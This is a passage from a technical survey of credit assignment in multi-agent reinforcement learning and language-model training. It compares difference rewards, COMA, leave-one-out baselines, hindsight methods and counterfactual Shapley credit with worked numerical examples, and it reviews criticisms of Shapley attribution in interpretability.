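Tumer and Wolpert tested aristocrat credit and wonderful life credit on a problem in which each agent controls one faulty measuring device and decides whether to include it in a group. The aim is to bring the group's average error close to zero. With 100 devices, agents that learned from the team's reward struggled, aristocrat credit did best, and a simple greedy search came in between. With 1,000 devices, aristocrat credit beat greedy search by a factor of about twenty. Wonderful life credit scaled less well, improving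 with the number of devices only about as fast as random choice did.

### Credits that do not add up

Neither utility satisfies efficiency. Take the two doors from before, where each agent either pushes or idles and the team earns 1 if the door opens. With idling as the default, the credits are:

| Door | Who pushes | Team reward | Wonderful life credits | Sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
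| Either agent suffices | Both | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Either agent suffices | Agent 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Both needed | Both | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | ½ and ½ |
| Both needed | Agent 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Aristocrat credit is even further from efficiency. Each agent's credit averages zero over its own actions, so the credits add up to zero on average, whatever the team's reward.

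Defenders say the credits need not sum to the team's reward, because each agent's credit enters only that agent's own update. They want the credit for an action to match what the action adds on average. Suppose two agents can push a door, the reward is 1 if it opens, and agent 2 pushes with probability q. If either agent can open the door alone, pushing by agent 1 raises the expected reward by 1 − q, and its wonderful life credit for pushing also averages 1 − q. Its Shapley value averages 1 − q/2, which is too high because it includes ½ for pushing when agent 2 would have opened the door anyway. If the door needs both agents, the true gain is q and wonderful life credit averages q, but the Shapley value averages q/2, which is too low.

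These errors can change what an agent learns when pushing carries a penalty. Suppose one push is enough to earn the team's reward of 1, and each push subtracts 0.3. The team gets 0.4 if both agents push and 0.7 if only one does, so agent 1 should idle when agent 2 is pushing. Wonderful life credit gives agent 1 −0.3 for pushing and 0 for idling, so it learns to idle. The Shapley value gives it 0.2 for pushing and 0 for idling, so it learns to keep pushing. The two agents' Shapley values add up to 0.4, as efficiency requires, but they aren't aligned with the team's reward.

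This result depends on treating absent agents as idle. Ben-Gal and Tong show that the Shapley value does give the right average update if the trainer instead redraws absent agents' actions from their policies. But each marginal contribution that goes into the Shapley value then gives the right average update on its own, so the axioms aren't the reason the Shapley value does.

Among credits with the right average, the best is the one with the least noise. If pushing is free and both agents push with even odds, the number of episodes agent 1 must average before the noise in its update is as small as the signal is:

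| Credit | Either agent suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 11 | 3 |
| Team reward minus its average | 2 | 2 |
| Wonderful life credit | 3 | 3 |
| Aristocrat credit | 1 | 1 |

Aristocrat credit does best by a clear margin. Wonderful life credit does slightly worse than the team's reward with an ordinary baseline, so comparing outcomes with and without an agent doesn't necessarily reduce noise.

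### COMA

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought aristocrat credit to deep reinforcement learning. Their method, COMA, appeared at a conference the following year and became the standard example of a counterfactual baseline. It works as follows:

1. A central network, the critic, sees the full state of the environment and every agent's action. It estimates the Q-value of the joint action. The agents' policies see only their own observations and past actions, so they can run without the critic after training.
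2. To judge agent i, the critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one Q-value for each action that agent i could have taken.
3. The method averages these Q-values, weighted by agent i's current probabilities. This average is the counterfactual baseline.
4. Agent i's credit is the Q-value of the action it took minus the baseline.
5. The method multiplies this credit by ∇ log π and updates agent i's policy.

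For example, suppose an agent attacks with probability ½ and retreats or waits with probability ¼ each, and the Q-values are 10, 4 and 4 respectively. The baseline is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Attacking gets a credit of +3, and the other two actions each get −3.

The expected gradient stays the same for the reason Williams gave for a single learner. Once the state and the teammates' actions are fixed, the baseline is the same whatever agent i does, so its average effect is zero. This holds for every state and every set of teammates' actions, so it also holds on average. The argument requires agent i to choose without seeing its teammates' actions at that step, because otherwise its choice would be correlated with the baseline.

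The baseline also depends on agent i's policy. This made the aristocrat utility awkward for methods that learn values, because the credit changes whenever the policy changes, and the policy in turn depends on the credit. This dependence isn't a problem in a policy gradient, because the baseline's average effect on the gradient is zero for any policy.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives two reasons for COMA's baseline: lower variance and better credit assignment. The baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so better credit assignment can only help by reducing variance. Ben-Gal and Tong prove this for every signal that subtracts a baseline independent of the agent's own output.

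Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft battles against the game's built-in AI. The most useful comparison is with a version that has the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline, which estimates the value of the state. The mean win rates, in per cent, were:

| Battle | Ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 39 | 47 |

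The counterfactual baseline helped in all four battles, but in the fourth a hand-written rule (run into range, then attack one enemy at a time) won 63 per cent of the time. COMA also did badly on the harder maps in the 2021 comparison by Li, Kuang and colleagues.

The guarantee about the expected gradient may not help much in practice, because it covers only the baseline. COMA also uses the critic to estimate the value of the action the agent took, and errors in that estimate can push the policy in the wrong direction.

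### Difference rewards without a critic

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) attributes COMA's problems in larger teams to its critic. A Q-value includes all future rewards, so the critic's training targets are themselves estimates, and they shift as it learns. The paper's method, Dr.Reinforce, applies the aristocrat utility to the immediate reward at each step, then credits an action with the discounted sum of the resulting values from that step onwards. If the reward function is unknown, a variant, Dr.ReinforceR, learns it by ordinary regression.

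They tested both versions in two grid worlds. In one, predators had to stay close to a moving prey. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that each learned independently from the team's reward, while Dr.ReinforceR came close to the version with exact rewards. In the other, agents had to spread out over landmarks. Dr.ReinforceR again beat COMA but fell short of the exact version in larger teams, which shows that an accurate counterfactual helps but is hard to learn.

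Castellini and colleagues also claim that their credit leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Their proof assumes that everything they subtract is independent of the current action. That is true of the term for the current step, but the later terms depend on later states, which the current action can affect.

Suppose an agent can go left, to a room where every action earns 10, or right, to a room where every action earns 0. In either room, the aristocrat utility compares the agent's action with the average action in the same room, so the credit there is 0. The agent therefore gets no credit for going left. Every later term averages zero, so on average Dr.Reinforce learns only from the immediate reward. It can still do well when good moves are rewarded immediately, as a step towards a landmark is. COMA doesn't have this flaw, because the Q-value of going left includes the 10.

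### Leave-one-out credit for language models

Counterfactuals are easier to obtain for language models, because a trainer can run a model again from the same text. The simplest descendant of these methods is the *leave-one-out baseline*. The trainer samples n answers to a prompt and subtracts from each answer's reward the mean reward of the others. Because the answers are sampled independently, subtracting this mean doesn't change the expected gradient. GRPO instead subtracts the mean of the whole group, which gives the leave-one-out result multiplied by (n − 1)/n, and then divides by the standard deviation.

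*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline for teams of language models that communicate through text. Its method, C3, returns to the point just before a message, substitutes alternative messages from the same model, and lets the rest of the team finish from each one. An alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives. This estimate is unbiased if the recorded text contains everything that affects what happens next.

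They also measured how accurate the credits were. With four continuations for each alternative, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A learned critic's correlation with the reference was only 0.29, which supports Castellini and colleagues' complaint about critics.

A team of two models, one that plans and one that solves, reached 82.8 per cent on the MATH500 mathematics benchmark when trained with C3, compared with 74.5 per cent with a shared score and 69.3 per cent with MAPPO. These runs limited each generation to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the gains over the starting model were much smaller, averaging 2.3 points for C3 and 1.2 for MAPPO across four benchmarks.

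*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian et al., 2026) adapts the aristocrat utility to agents that act in turn. Holding every teammate's action fixed makes little sense when later agents respond to earlier ones. An agent's credit is therefore the expected team reward just after it acts minus the expected reward just before, with later agents free to respond to each alternative. To avoid extra reward evaluations, COSAC estimates these expectations from a regression in which each agent's action contributes separately to the reward.

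An experiment on a simulated task compared the methods under an equal budget of reward evaluations, measuring regret, the reward lost while learning. With two agents, a shared reward had slightly lower regret than COSAC (0.116 compared with 0.125). With ten agents, COSAC had lower regret (0.102 compared with 0.125). C3 came last with ten agents, at 0.273, because its reruns used up much of the budget. In a game where the reward depended on a combination of two agents' actions, COSAC had higher regret than the shared reward (0.144 compared with 0.104). Adding terms for pairs of actions to the regression lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084.

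Ben-Gal and Tong also found that better credit matters more in larger teams. A team of nine language models and a router learned faster with difference credit than with the shared reward, and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three models, training was not clearly better under either method. This would make sense if the benefit comes from removing teammates' noise, since a small team has little of it.

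### When a redundant agent gets nothing

Difference rewards have trouble when either of two agents can open a door alone. If both push, neither gets credit, so neither learns anything from the success.

This case arises in language-model training when the goal is for at least one of k answers to be correct, an objective known as pass@k. Removing one correct answer makes no difference if another is correct. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that leave-one-out credit is 1 for an answer that is the only correct one in its group and 0 for any other answer, so most groups produce no update. With four answers that are each correct half the time, a quarter of the groups produce an update. If each is correct 90 per cent of the time, only about one group in 280 does.

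Defenders reply that zero is the right credit. When each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, a group of four already contains at least one correct answer 99.99 per cent of the time, so there is almost nothing left to gain. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) differentiates the objective directly and reaches the same conclusion, that the weight on an answer falls to zero once pass@k is guaranteed.

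In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat zero credit for an unneeded contribution as an advantage. In their method, CCPO, one model writes some reasoning and another uses it to solve a mathematics problem. The first model's credit is the reward with its reasoning minus the reward when the solver works alone. If the solver would have succeeded anyway, the first model gets 0. They say this removes a "spurious positive update" and discourages free-riding. Such updates are spurious individually, but under a shared reward they cancel out on average.

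CCPO beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five benchmarks. These were single runs, and CCPO used extra evaluations. Its worst result was a fall from 57.5 to 45 per cent on one small benchmark. The shared reward did best against CCPO where the solver could already solve many problems alone, which is where the first model is most often redundant. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solver's reward reduces noise only if that reward is a better baseline than zero, and they don't claim that it always is.

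Credit that is right on average is also of little use if the learner rarely receives a signal. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses this by sampling more than k answers. It credits each answer with what it adds to the best reward in a set of k, summed over all the sets that contain it and divided by the total number of sets of k. Suppose k is 2 and two of four answers are correct. Removing either correct answer from the full group doesn't change the best reward, but each one adds 1 to the best reward in two of the three pairs that contain it.

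This method resembles the Shapley value, which gives every coalition size the same total weight, but it uses only sets of k answers because the trainer wants the best of k. The objective determines the weights, so axioms aren't needed to set them.

The same approach offers an alternative to ShapE-GRPO, which also rewards a set for its best member. However, the proof requires independent answers, and ShapE-GRPO's candidates are not independent, because the model writes them one after another and later ones can depend on earlier ones.

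Some researchers accept a biased gradient in return for more frequent updates. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) trains several policies so that the best of their answers is good. It starts from leave-one-out credit, then replaces the baseline with the group's mean reward, which gives a denser signal but biases the gradient.

Another reason to give a redundant agent credit is that it may be useful as a backup. Difference rewards can reflect this if the backup is sometimes needed during training. If agent 2 fails to push one time in ten, pushing by agent 1 raises the expected reward by 0.1, and its credit for pushing averages 0.1. If agent 2 never fails in training, keeping a backup does not raise the team's expected reward, so the gradient does not favor it. The Shapley value gives agent 1 a credit of ½ whenever both push, regardless of how often agent 2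 fails.

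## The case for causal credit

Supporters of causal credit want to extend the comparison behind difference rewards to every action in a long sequence and use it to separate skill from luck. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) imagine two people who each buy a lottery ticket with their favourite numbers. One wins a million dollars, but didn't choose any better than the other. A learner that credits the winning numbers needs many more draws to learn that the choice doesn't matter.

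Pan and Schölkopf split each return into the return expected at the start, a part due to the agent's actions, and a part due to chance. Suppose an agent can take 3 or bet on a fair coin that pays 10 or nothing, and does each half the time. Its expected return is 4. Choosing to bet raises this to 5, so the action contributed +1. Winning raises it to 10, so luck contributed +5. The action's part is its advantage as usually defined, the expected return after the action minus the expected return before it.

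An advantage averages over everything that might happen after the action. Other methods also use what actually happened.

### Credit in hindsight

Policy gradient methods usually credit an action with all the rewards that follow it, and many give less weight to later rewards. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues object in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) that this uses time as a proxy for cause and effect. Their method, HCA, estimates how likely the agent is to have taken an action, given a state it later reached, and divides this by the probability the policy originally gave that action.

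Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability and sometimes finds treasure worth 10. If it went left in 80 per cent of the episodes that reach the treasure, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for left and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for right. Each find then counts as 16 towards the value of going left and 4 towards the value of going right, whichever way the agent went. A ratio of 1 means the action was irrelevant, and the reward drops out of its advantage. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) applies hindsight to language models that act over many steps. When rewards are 0 or 1, the method uses the actions that occur in successful runs, and when rewards are graded, it weights each run by its return.

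*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses hindsight to choose a better baseline. In its example, Alice plays football badly, but her team wins because her new teammate Megan is very good. Alice expected an even chance of winning. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, her baseline is 0, so the win reinforces all her mistakes. A baseline that takes Megan's skill into account would be close to 1, leaving Alice with almost no credit.

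"Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" proves that a baseline can use any information from the future, as long as that information is independent of the action being judged, given the state. Such a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged and doesn't increase the variance of the credit. COMA's baseline, which uses the teammates' actions, is a special case. To find such information, the method trains a network to summarise each episode so that the summary predicts the return but doesn't reveal the action. If the summary does reveal the action, the baseline absorbs some of the credit the action deserves. This made the method worse than an ordinary policy gradient on a simple task with very little noise.

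On a harder task, an agent had to pick up a key, collect ten apples in the next room and then open a door for a reward of 1. The apples were worth 1 or 10 each, at random, which made the key's effect hard to see. A standard method with a learned baseline needed about three billion steps to reach an 80 per cent chance of opening the door, while Mesnard and colleagues' method solved the task quickly and consistently.

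*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) identifies a flaw in HCA. In a simplified version of the key task, the state records whether the agent is holding the key. Every state among the apples therefore reveals that the agent picked up the key, so HCA credits that action for the apples. If states reveal all earlier actions, HCA becomes equivalent to REINFORCE. The paper's method, COCOA, measures how much more likely the action made the *reward*. Picking up the key makes the door's reward more likely but has no effect on the apples, so it gets no credit for them.

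COCOA kept learning well as the distance between key and door grew, while the methods it was compared with got worse. Its simplest version identifies rewards by their size, so it did less well when some apples were worth as much as the treasure behind the door. A version that learned to identify the objects that gave the rewards was robust to this. Meulemans and colleagues point out that COCOA compares actions across possible futures. It doesn't estimate what a different action would have led to in the same episode with the same random events.

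### Counterfactual replay

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) do ask this in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. They start from a framework for explaining why an outcome occurred, from *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025), and use it for training.

They use a structural causal model, which computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. In reinforcement learning, the state and some noise determine the action. The state, the action and more noise then determine the reward and the next state. Fixing all the noise therefore fixes the episode, so one can change an action, keep the same noise and work out what would have happened.

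The players are the T actions in a recorded episode with return Y. For any set of them, the method works as follows:

1. Start a replay from the same first state.
2. At each step in the set, draw a new action from a default policy.
3. At any other step, keep the recorded action if the replay is in the recorded state. If it is in a different state, draw an action from the current policy.
4. If the state and action both match the record, reuse the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise, draw new ones.
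5. Subtract the replay's return from Y. This loss is the value of the set.

Each action's credit is its Shapley value in this game, which Li and colleagues call its φ-value. The default policy could choose at random or follow a fixed reference. In training, Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the default, so credit measures whether an action did better than what the agent usually does.

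They estimate the φ-values from a sample of sets, mostly very small or very large ones, because these carry the most weight in the Shapley formula. Each replay helps estimate all T credits at once.

### Which luck stays the same

The effect of keeping the noise depends on how the noise is modelled. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the return is 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if the agent takes action 1 instead of action 0. If the same coin flip applies to both actions, switching to action 1 always adds 1. If each action has its own coin, switching can change the return by 1, 101 or −99.

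Both models have an average effect of 1 and produce the same data for an agent that takes one action per episode. Mesnard and colleagues had already noted that several causal models can fit the same distribution. Li and colleagues assume independent noise for different state-action pairs. They correctly say that this restricts only how the model represents the problem, but the representation determines the credits. Their coin example uses a single flip, while their replay rule draws a new reward when the action changes, unless the coin is part of the state.

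This matters in their main example, SkillLuck. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, one final action earns 1 and the other earns 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 0 or 1 with even odds whatever the agent does. If the agent chooses at random, the replay rule gives these credits:

| Episode | First action | Last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, reward 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
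| Skill, reward 0 | −1/8 | −3/8 |
| Luck, reward 1 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Luck, reward 0 | −3/16 | −3/16 |

Li and colleagues say that the last action gets no credit on the luck branch, and that the first action gets more credit for a skilled win than on the luck branch. Both claims hold when credit is averaged over the coin flip. In a single lucky win, however, the last action gets 3/16 credit despite having no effect on the result, and the first action gets more credit than it does for a skilled win. In the version they use for training, the luck branch gives its reward early. The last action then gets exactly zero credit there, but the action taken when the reward arrives gets credit for the coin flip instead.

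### Four causal requirements

Li and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but justify it mainly by causation instead of fairness. They want credit to meet four requirements:

- *Causal admissibility.* An action that didn't cause the outcome gets zero credit.
- *Causal power.* An action that did cause the outcome gets credit other than zero.
- *Causal normality.* If two actions have equal effects, the one whose alternatives are more probable under the default policy gets more credit.
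- *Causal effect scaling.* Under the same default policy, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

These requirements are closer to what a learner needs than a rule for dividing a shared payoff. Admissibility is almost the null player axiom, and it is useful in training because an action that gets zero credit adds no noise to the update.

The proof of causal power doesn't work, though. Li and colleagues argue that if an action matters, at least one of its marginal contributions isn't zero, so the weighted sum isn't zero either, because all the Shapley weights are positive. But contributions with opposite signs can cancel, so the sum can still be zero.

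Suppose a lamp is on when two switches are in the same position, and the team earns 1 if it is on. The agent sets both switches up, as its policy always does, while the default policy sets both down. Replacing either action alone turns the lamp off, so v(1) = v(2) = 1. Replacing both leaves it on, so v(12) = 0. Each action therefore contributes +1 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second, and its Shapley value is

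½ × 1 + ½ × (0 − 1) = 0.

Both actions get zero credit, although changing either one would have turned off the lamp. No way of dividing the credit can satisfy causal power along with efficiency and symmetry, because symmetry makes the two credits equal and efficiency makes them add up to zero, so both have to be zero.

The four requirements also don't single out the Shapley value. Li and colleagues' arguments for them assume only that credit is an average of marginal contributions with positive weights. The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, is also such an average. In an appendix, they add efficiency as a fifth desirable property, which the Shapley value satisfies and the Banzhaf value generally doesn't. Efficiency is one of Shapley's original axioms, so the causal argument still depends on one of those axioms to arrive at his formula.

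### Do the new rewards preserve the gradient?

Li and colleagues replace the environment's rewards with the φ-values and claim that this leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. Their lemma multiplies each action's direction, ∇ log π, by that action's own credit, but their proof uses the sum of all the credits. By efficiency, this sum is the original return minus the return of a replay with every action replaced, and the replay's return acts as a baseline that doesn't change the average gradient. The proof therefore justifies multiplying every action's direction by the total credit, but it doesn't show that each action's own credit is enough.

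A two-step problem shows the difference. The agent chooses between two actions, sees which one it took, and chooses between two actions again, with even odds each time. It then receives a reward R that depends on both choices. Let m be the average reward overall, m₁ the average after the first action it took, and m′ the average after the other first action, so m = (m₁ + m′)/2. With the agent's own policy as the default, the values are:

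| Actions replaced | Average return of the replay | Value of the set |
|---|---|---|
| First | ½R + ½m′ | ½(R − m′) |
| Second | m₁ | R − m₁ |
| Both | m | R − m |

In the first row, the new action is the same as the old one half the time, and nothing changes. The rest of the time, the replay reaches a different state and has to redraw the second action as well. Averaging over the two orders gives the credits:

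- second action: ½(R − m₁) + ½[(R − m) − ½(R − m′)] = ¾(R − m₁)
- first action: (R − m) − ¾(R − m₁) = (m₁ − m) + ¼(R − m₁).

The true gradient for the second action is the average of (R − m₁) × ∇ log π(a₂). The second action's credit gives only ¾ of this. The other ¼ is in the first action's credit, where the term m₁ − m makes no difference because it doesn't depend on the second action. Multiplying ∇ log π(a₂) by the sum of both credits, R − m, restores the full gradient. But then both actions get the same number, as in REINFORCE with a baseline, so dividing the credit has no effect.

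The quarter is missing because replacing the first action can also redraw the second, and replacing the second then makes no further difference. This doesn't happen when all members of a team act at once, and in that case redrawing absent agents' actions gives the right gradient.

Li and colleagues' training algorithm, φ-PPO, credits each action with its own φ-value and those of later actions. The first action therefore gets its full gradient, but the second still gets only ¾ of its gradient. This matters because the fraction varies, so the update isn't just a smaller one in the right direction. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, the second gets (1 + p)/2 of its gradient, which is 95 per cent when p is 0.9 and 55 per cent when p is 0.1.

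This can reverse the update if one parameter controls the second action in both cases. Suppose the parameter's gradient is +1 in the common case and −12 in the rare one. The true average is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, but the φ-values give 0.855 − 0.66, or about +0.2.

Li and colleagues also claim that the redistributed rewards have the same optimal policy as the original ones. Suppose room A offers 10 or 0, and room B offers 9 or 8. The best plan is to enter A and take 10. Under a policy that chooses at random, the average φ-values are −1.75 for entering A, +1.75 for entering B, +3.75 for taking 10 and +0.375 for taking 9. Entering A and taking 10 therefore totals 2, while entering B and taking 9 totals 2.125, so an agent that maximised these rewards would choose B. φ-PPO recalculates the credits as the policy changes, which can correct the mistake as the agent gets better at choosing in room A.

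Ordinary advantages avoid the problem. They total 3.25 for the best plan through A (−1.75, then +5) and 2.25 for the best plan through B. Deshmukh and colleagues aim for these advantages in COSAC, for agents that act in turn. They prove that subtracting the expected reward before an action minimizes the average squared credit among baselines that depend only on earlier actions.

### How well φ-PPO learned

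φ-PPO adds two things to PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. It uses φ-values as rewards, and it trains more often on past episodes in which some actions received large credits. A run counted as a success if the agent chose the best action with probability above 0.9, wherever its choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

In SkillLuck, each episode had 100 steps, and Li and colleagues trained 50 agents per method and noise level. Without noise, several rivals did as well as φ-PPO or better. When every reward included noise with a standard deviation of 3, φ-PPO beat all of them, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. The test was severe because the noise in the total return had a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the gap between the two branches was less than ½.

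In a simpler version, run 1,000 times per condition, only the first of 100 actions mattered, and the noise in each reward was 10. φ-PPO succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58 per cent and PPO in 5 per cent. φ-PPO needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but each one required a replay, so it used half as many simulated steps.

Li and colleagues attribute these results to shared noise that cancels when they subtract one return from the other. Under their replay rule, the noise shouldn't cancel for the first action, because changing that action leads to a different branch, where the replay draws every reward afresh. Subtracting the returns then doubles the variance. The perfect success rate suggests that their experiments may share noise between branches, which the rule as written doesn't allow. The explanation does work for the last action on the skill branch, because the replay reuses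 all the rewards before it.

Combinatorial Lock tests learning from delayed rewards. The agent has to choose correctly T times in a row to earn a reward of 1, and at every step it can take a shortcut that ends the episode with an immediate reward. The shortcut is always worth about half as much as finishing. Li and colleagues gave every method one successful episode to learn from and trained 20 agents at each of five values of T, from 5 to 25.

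φ-PPO was the only method that still worked beyond 10 steps, and all its rivals had collapsed by 15. It needed both of its additions. Without the preference for episodes with large credits, failures drowned out the one success, and PPO with that preference but without φ-values failed too. φ-PPO also got worse on the longest locks, because a replay with random changes almost never finishes. It used 16 replays per episode here, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it lost its advantage when they counted all the simulated steps.

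In the DoorKey experiment, which involved no training, Li and colleagues calculated φ-values for a 13-step solution to a small grid puzzle in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. With a random default policy, nearly all the steps got similar credit, tapering off after the door. With a default policy that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because this policy would have taken them anyway. The credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves that the default policy would have got wrong.

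Both sets of credits are reasonable answers to different questions. The experiment shows that, for training, the question "What caused the reward?" has no answer until someone chooses the default.

The method needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state. Li and colleagues expect little benefit when rewards are frequent and immediate or when the environment is deterministic. They leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

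### Fair credit and the road not taken

Li and colleagues use counterfactuals to define the game and then divide its value using Shapley's formula. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) ask in *It Pays to Brag?* whether fair credit could also depend on unused alternatives when the values for the actual outcome are held fixed. They consider a creator who can produce the same result in several ways, each with its own coalition values. For instance, a programmer might build on someone else's library or write everything from scratch.

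They prove that efficiency and additivity rule this out if credits can't be negative. Split the game into the values for the chosen route and the values for all the others. The second part adds nothing to the total on the chosen route, so by efficiency everyone's credit for it is zero. By additivity, only the first part counts. (A weaker condition than additivity is enough for their proof.)

Adding the null player axiom can give the creator bad incentives. Suppose a programmer can either use a library to produce something worth 1, with all the value coming from the library, or write everything from scratch to produce something worth 0.01. The programmer's Shapley value is 0 for the better option and 0.01 for the worse one. A learner trained on that credit would learn to write everything from scratch.

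The theorem assumes that an extra contributor never lowers the value, which often fails in training, but the example is a problem for Shapley credit even without the theorem. Doron-Arad and Mossel avoid the problem by giving up additivity and splitting the total equally among everyone who matters on at least one route. The programmer then gets ½ for using the library and 0.005 for starting from scratch. A difference reward would also favour the library, because any choice that raises the programmer's difference reward also raises the total.

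## Criticisms of Shapley attribution in interpretability

The Shapley value's best-known use in machine learning is in interpretability, the study of why models produce the outputs they do. The players are a model's input features, and the payoff is its prediction. A bank could use the credits to tell an applicant how much their income and debt each changed their loan score. SHAP, a popular tool introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values for this purpose. Critics say that the axioms don't guarantee good explanations either. Several of their objections also apply to training, but others don't, because a learner uses credit differently from a person.

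### Running a model without a feature

A model with ten inputs can't run on four, so someone has to decide what v(S) means when S leaves features out. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, sort the existing methods into two families. Both keep the features in S at their actual values and average the prediction over the rest:

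- *Conditional* values draw the missing features from cases that match the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- *Interventional* values draw the missing features without regard to the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

With no features known, both give the average prediction, so the credits divide the difference between this prediction and the average.

Suppose a model outputs its first feature and ignores its second, which is always a copy of the first. The features are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above average. Interventional Shapley values assign the whole ½ to the first feature. Conditional Shapley values assign ¼ to each, because knowing either feature is enough to predict the output.

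Conditional and interventional Shapley values both have defenders. If a lender's model uses postcodes but never sees race, conditional credit for race can expose redlining. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, favour interventional values because they treat attribution as a causal question, and changing an input changes the output only if the model uses that input.

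A problem with interventional values is that computing them requires running the model on combinations of features that never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Holding the first two fixed while redrawing the third produces impossible inputs, which the model learned nothing about in training. They also cite a 2020 demonstration in which Slack and others built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases SHAP generates, so SHAP's explanations made the models look fair.

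Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that conditional Shapley values can fail even on simple data. If every value in a case is unique in the data set, any one feature identifies the case. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. They trained a linear model on records of diabetes patients, and although it used only three of the ten features, the other seven still got conditional credit. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical credit.

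Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless for explanation because there are so many Shapley values. The theorem guarantees a unique division of credit only for a given game, and it doesn't determine which game to use. They also found a mistake in the original argument for SHAP. It claimed uniqueness without requiring symmetry, but dividing credit according to a single fixed order of arrival also meets the remaining requirements.

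One proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces missing features with values from a chosen reference case, so a feature that the model ignores always gets zero credit. With some extra axioms, it is the only method that satisfies them all. But if one of those axioms is changed, the only such method is a rival, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference case to the actual one. The two methods can give different credit for the same output. For a model that outputs (x₁ + x₂)³, with actual values of 5 and 1 and a reference of zero, Baseline Shapley divides the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36.

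The usual reply to such criticism is that the chosen game is at fault, not the axioms. One of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples supports this reply more than they suggest. They report that conditional credit violates additivity, because a feature y gets 22.5 from one model and nothing from another, but 13.25 from the sum of the two. However, they count only y as a player in the first model, only x in the second, and both in the sum. If both are players throughout, y gets 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that the axioms hold for the game v, but they complain that people want the axioms to hold for the model f.

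Training inherits the whole problem, since a trainer also has to decide what a team does without one of its agents.

### A duplicate changes everyone's share

Someone also has to decide what counts as a player. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each 0 or 1 with even odds, and both are 1. The prediction is 1 and the average is ¼, which leaves ¾ to divide, so A and B get 3/8 each. Now add a feature C that always equals B. The predictions stay the same, but the conditional credits change:

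| Players | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3/8 | 3/8 | – | 3/4 |
| A, B and the copy C | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/4 |

B and its copy together get 1/3, which is less than B got alone. In the general formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive, A's credit without the copy is half of what A adds alone plus half of what it adds to B. With the copy, the weights become one third and two thirds, because B or its copy arrives before A in two thirds of the orders. The copy only splits B's share if A and B contribute independently, but it also changes A's share if they interact. Two auditors checking the same model for fairness could therefore reach different conclusions about a protected feature because only one of them listed another feature that matches it.

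Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley Values*, propose dropping symmetry and averaging only over orders in which causes arrive before their effects. If B causes its copy C, then B always comes before C, and C gets nothing. If the three remaining orders count equally, A gets 5/12 and B gets 1/3, because B arrives before A in two of them. C then still shifts credit from B to A, although Kumar and colleagues say that A and B get the same credits as they would without C.

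The same thing happens in training. Suppose a team earns 1 if agent A and at least one helper take part. A's Shapley value is ½ with one helper and 2/3 with two interchangeable helpers, although the team loses 1 without A in both cases. A's difference reward, which measures that loss, stays at 1. Under Shapley credit, the strength of A's training signal depends on the number of interchangeable helpers. A trainer who divides a language model's answer into steps faces the same choice as the auditor, because splitting one step in two can change the credit for all the others.

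### A share is not a direction

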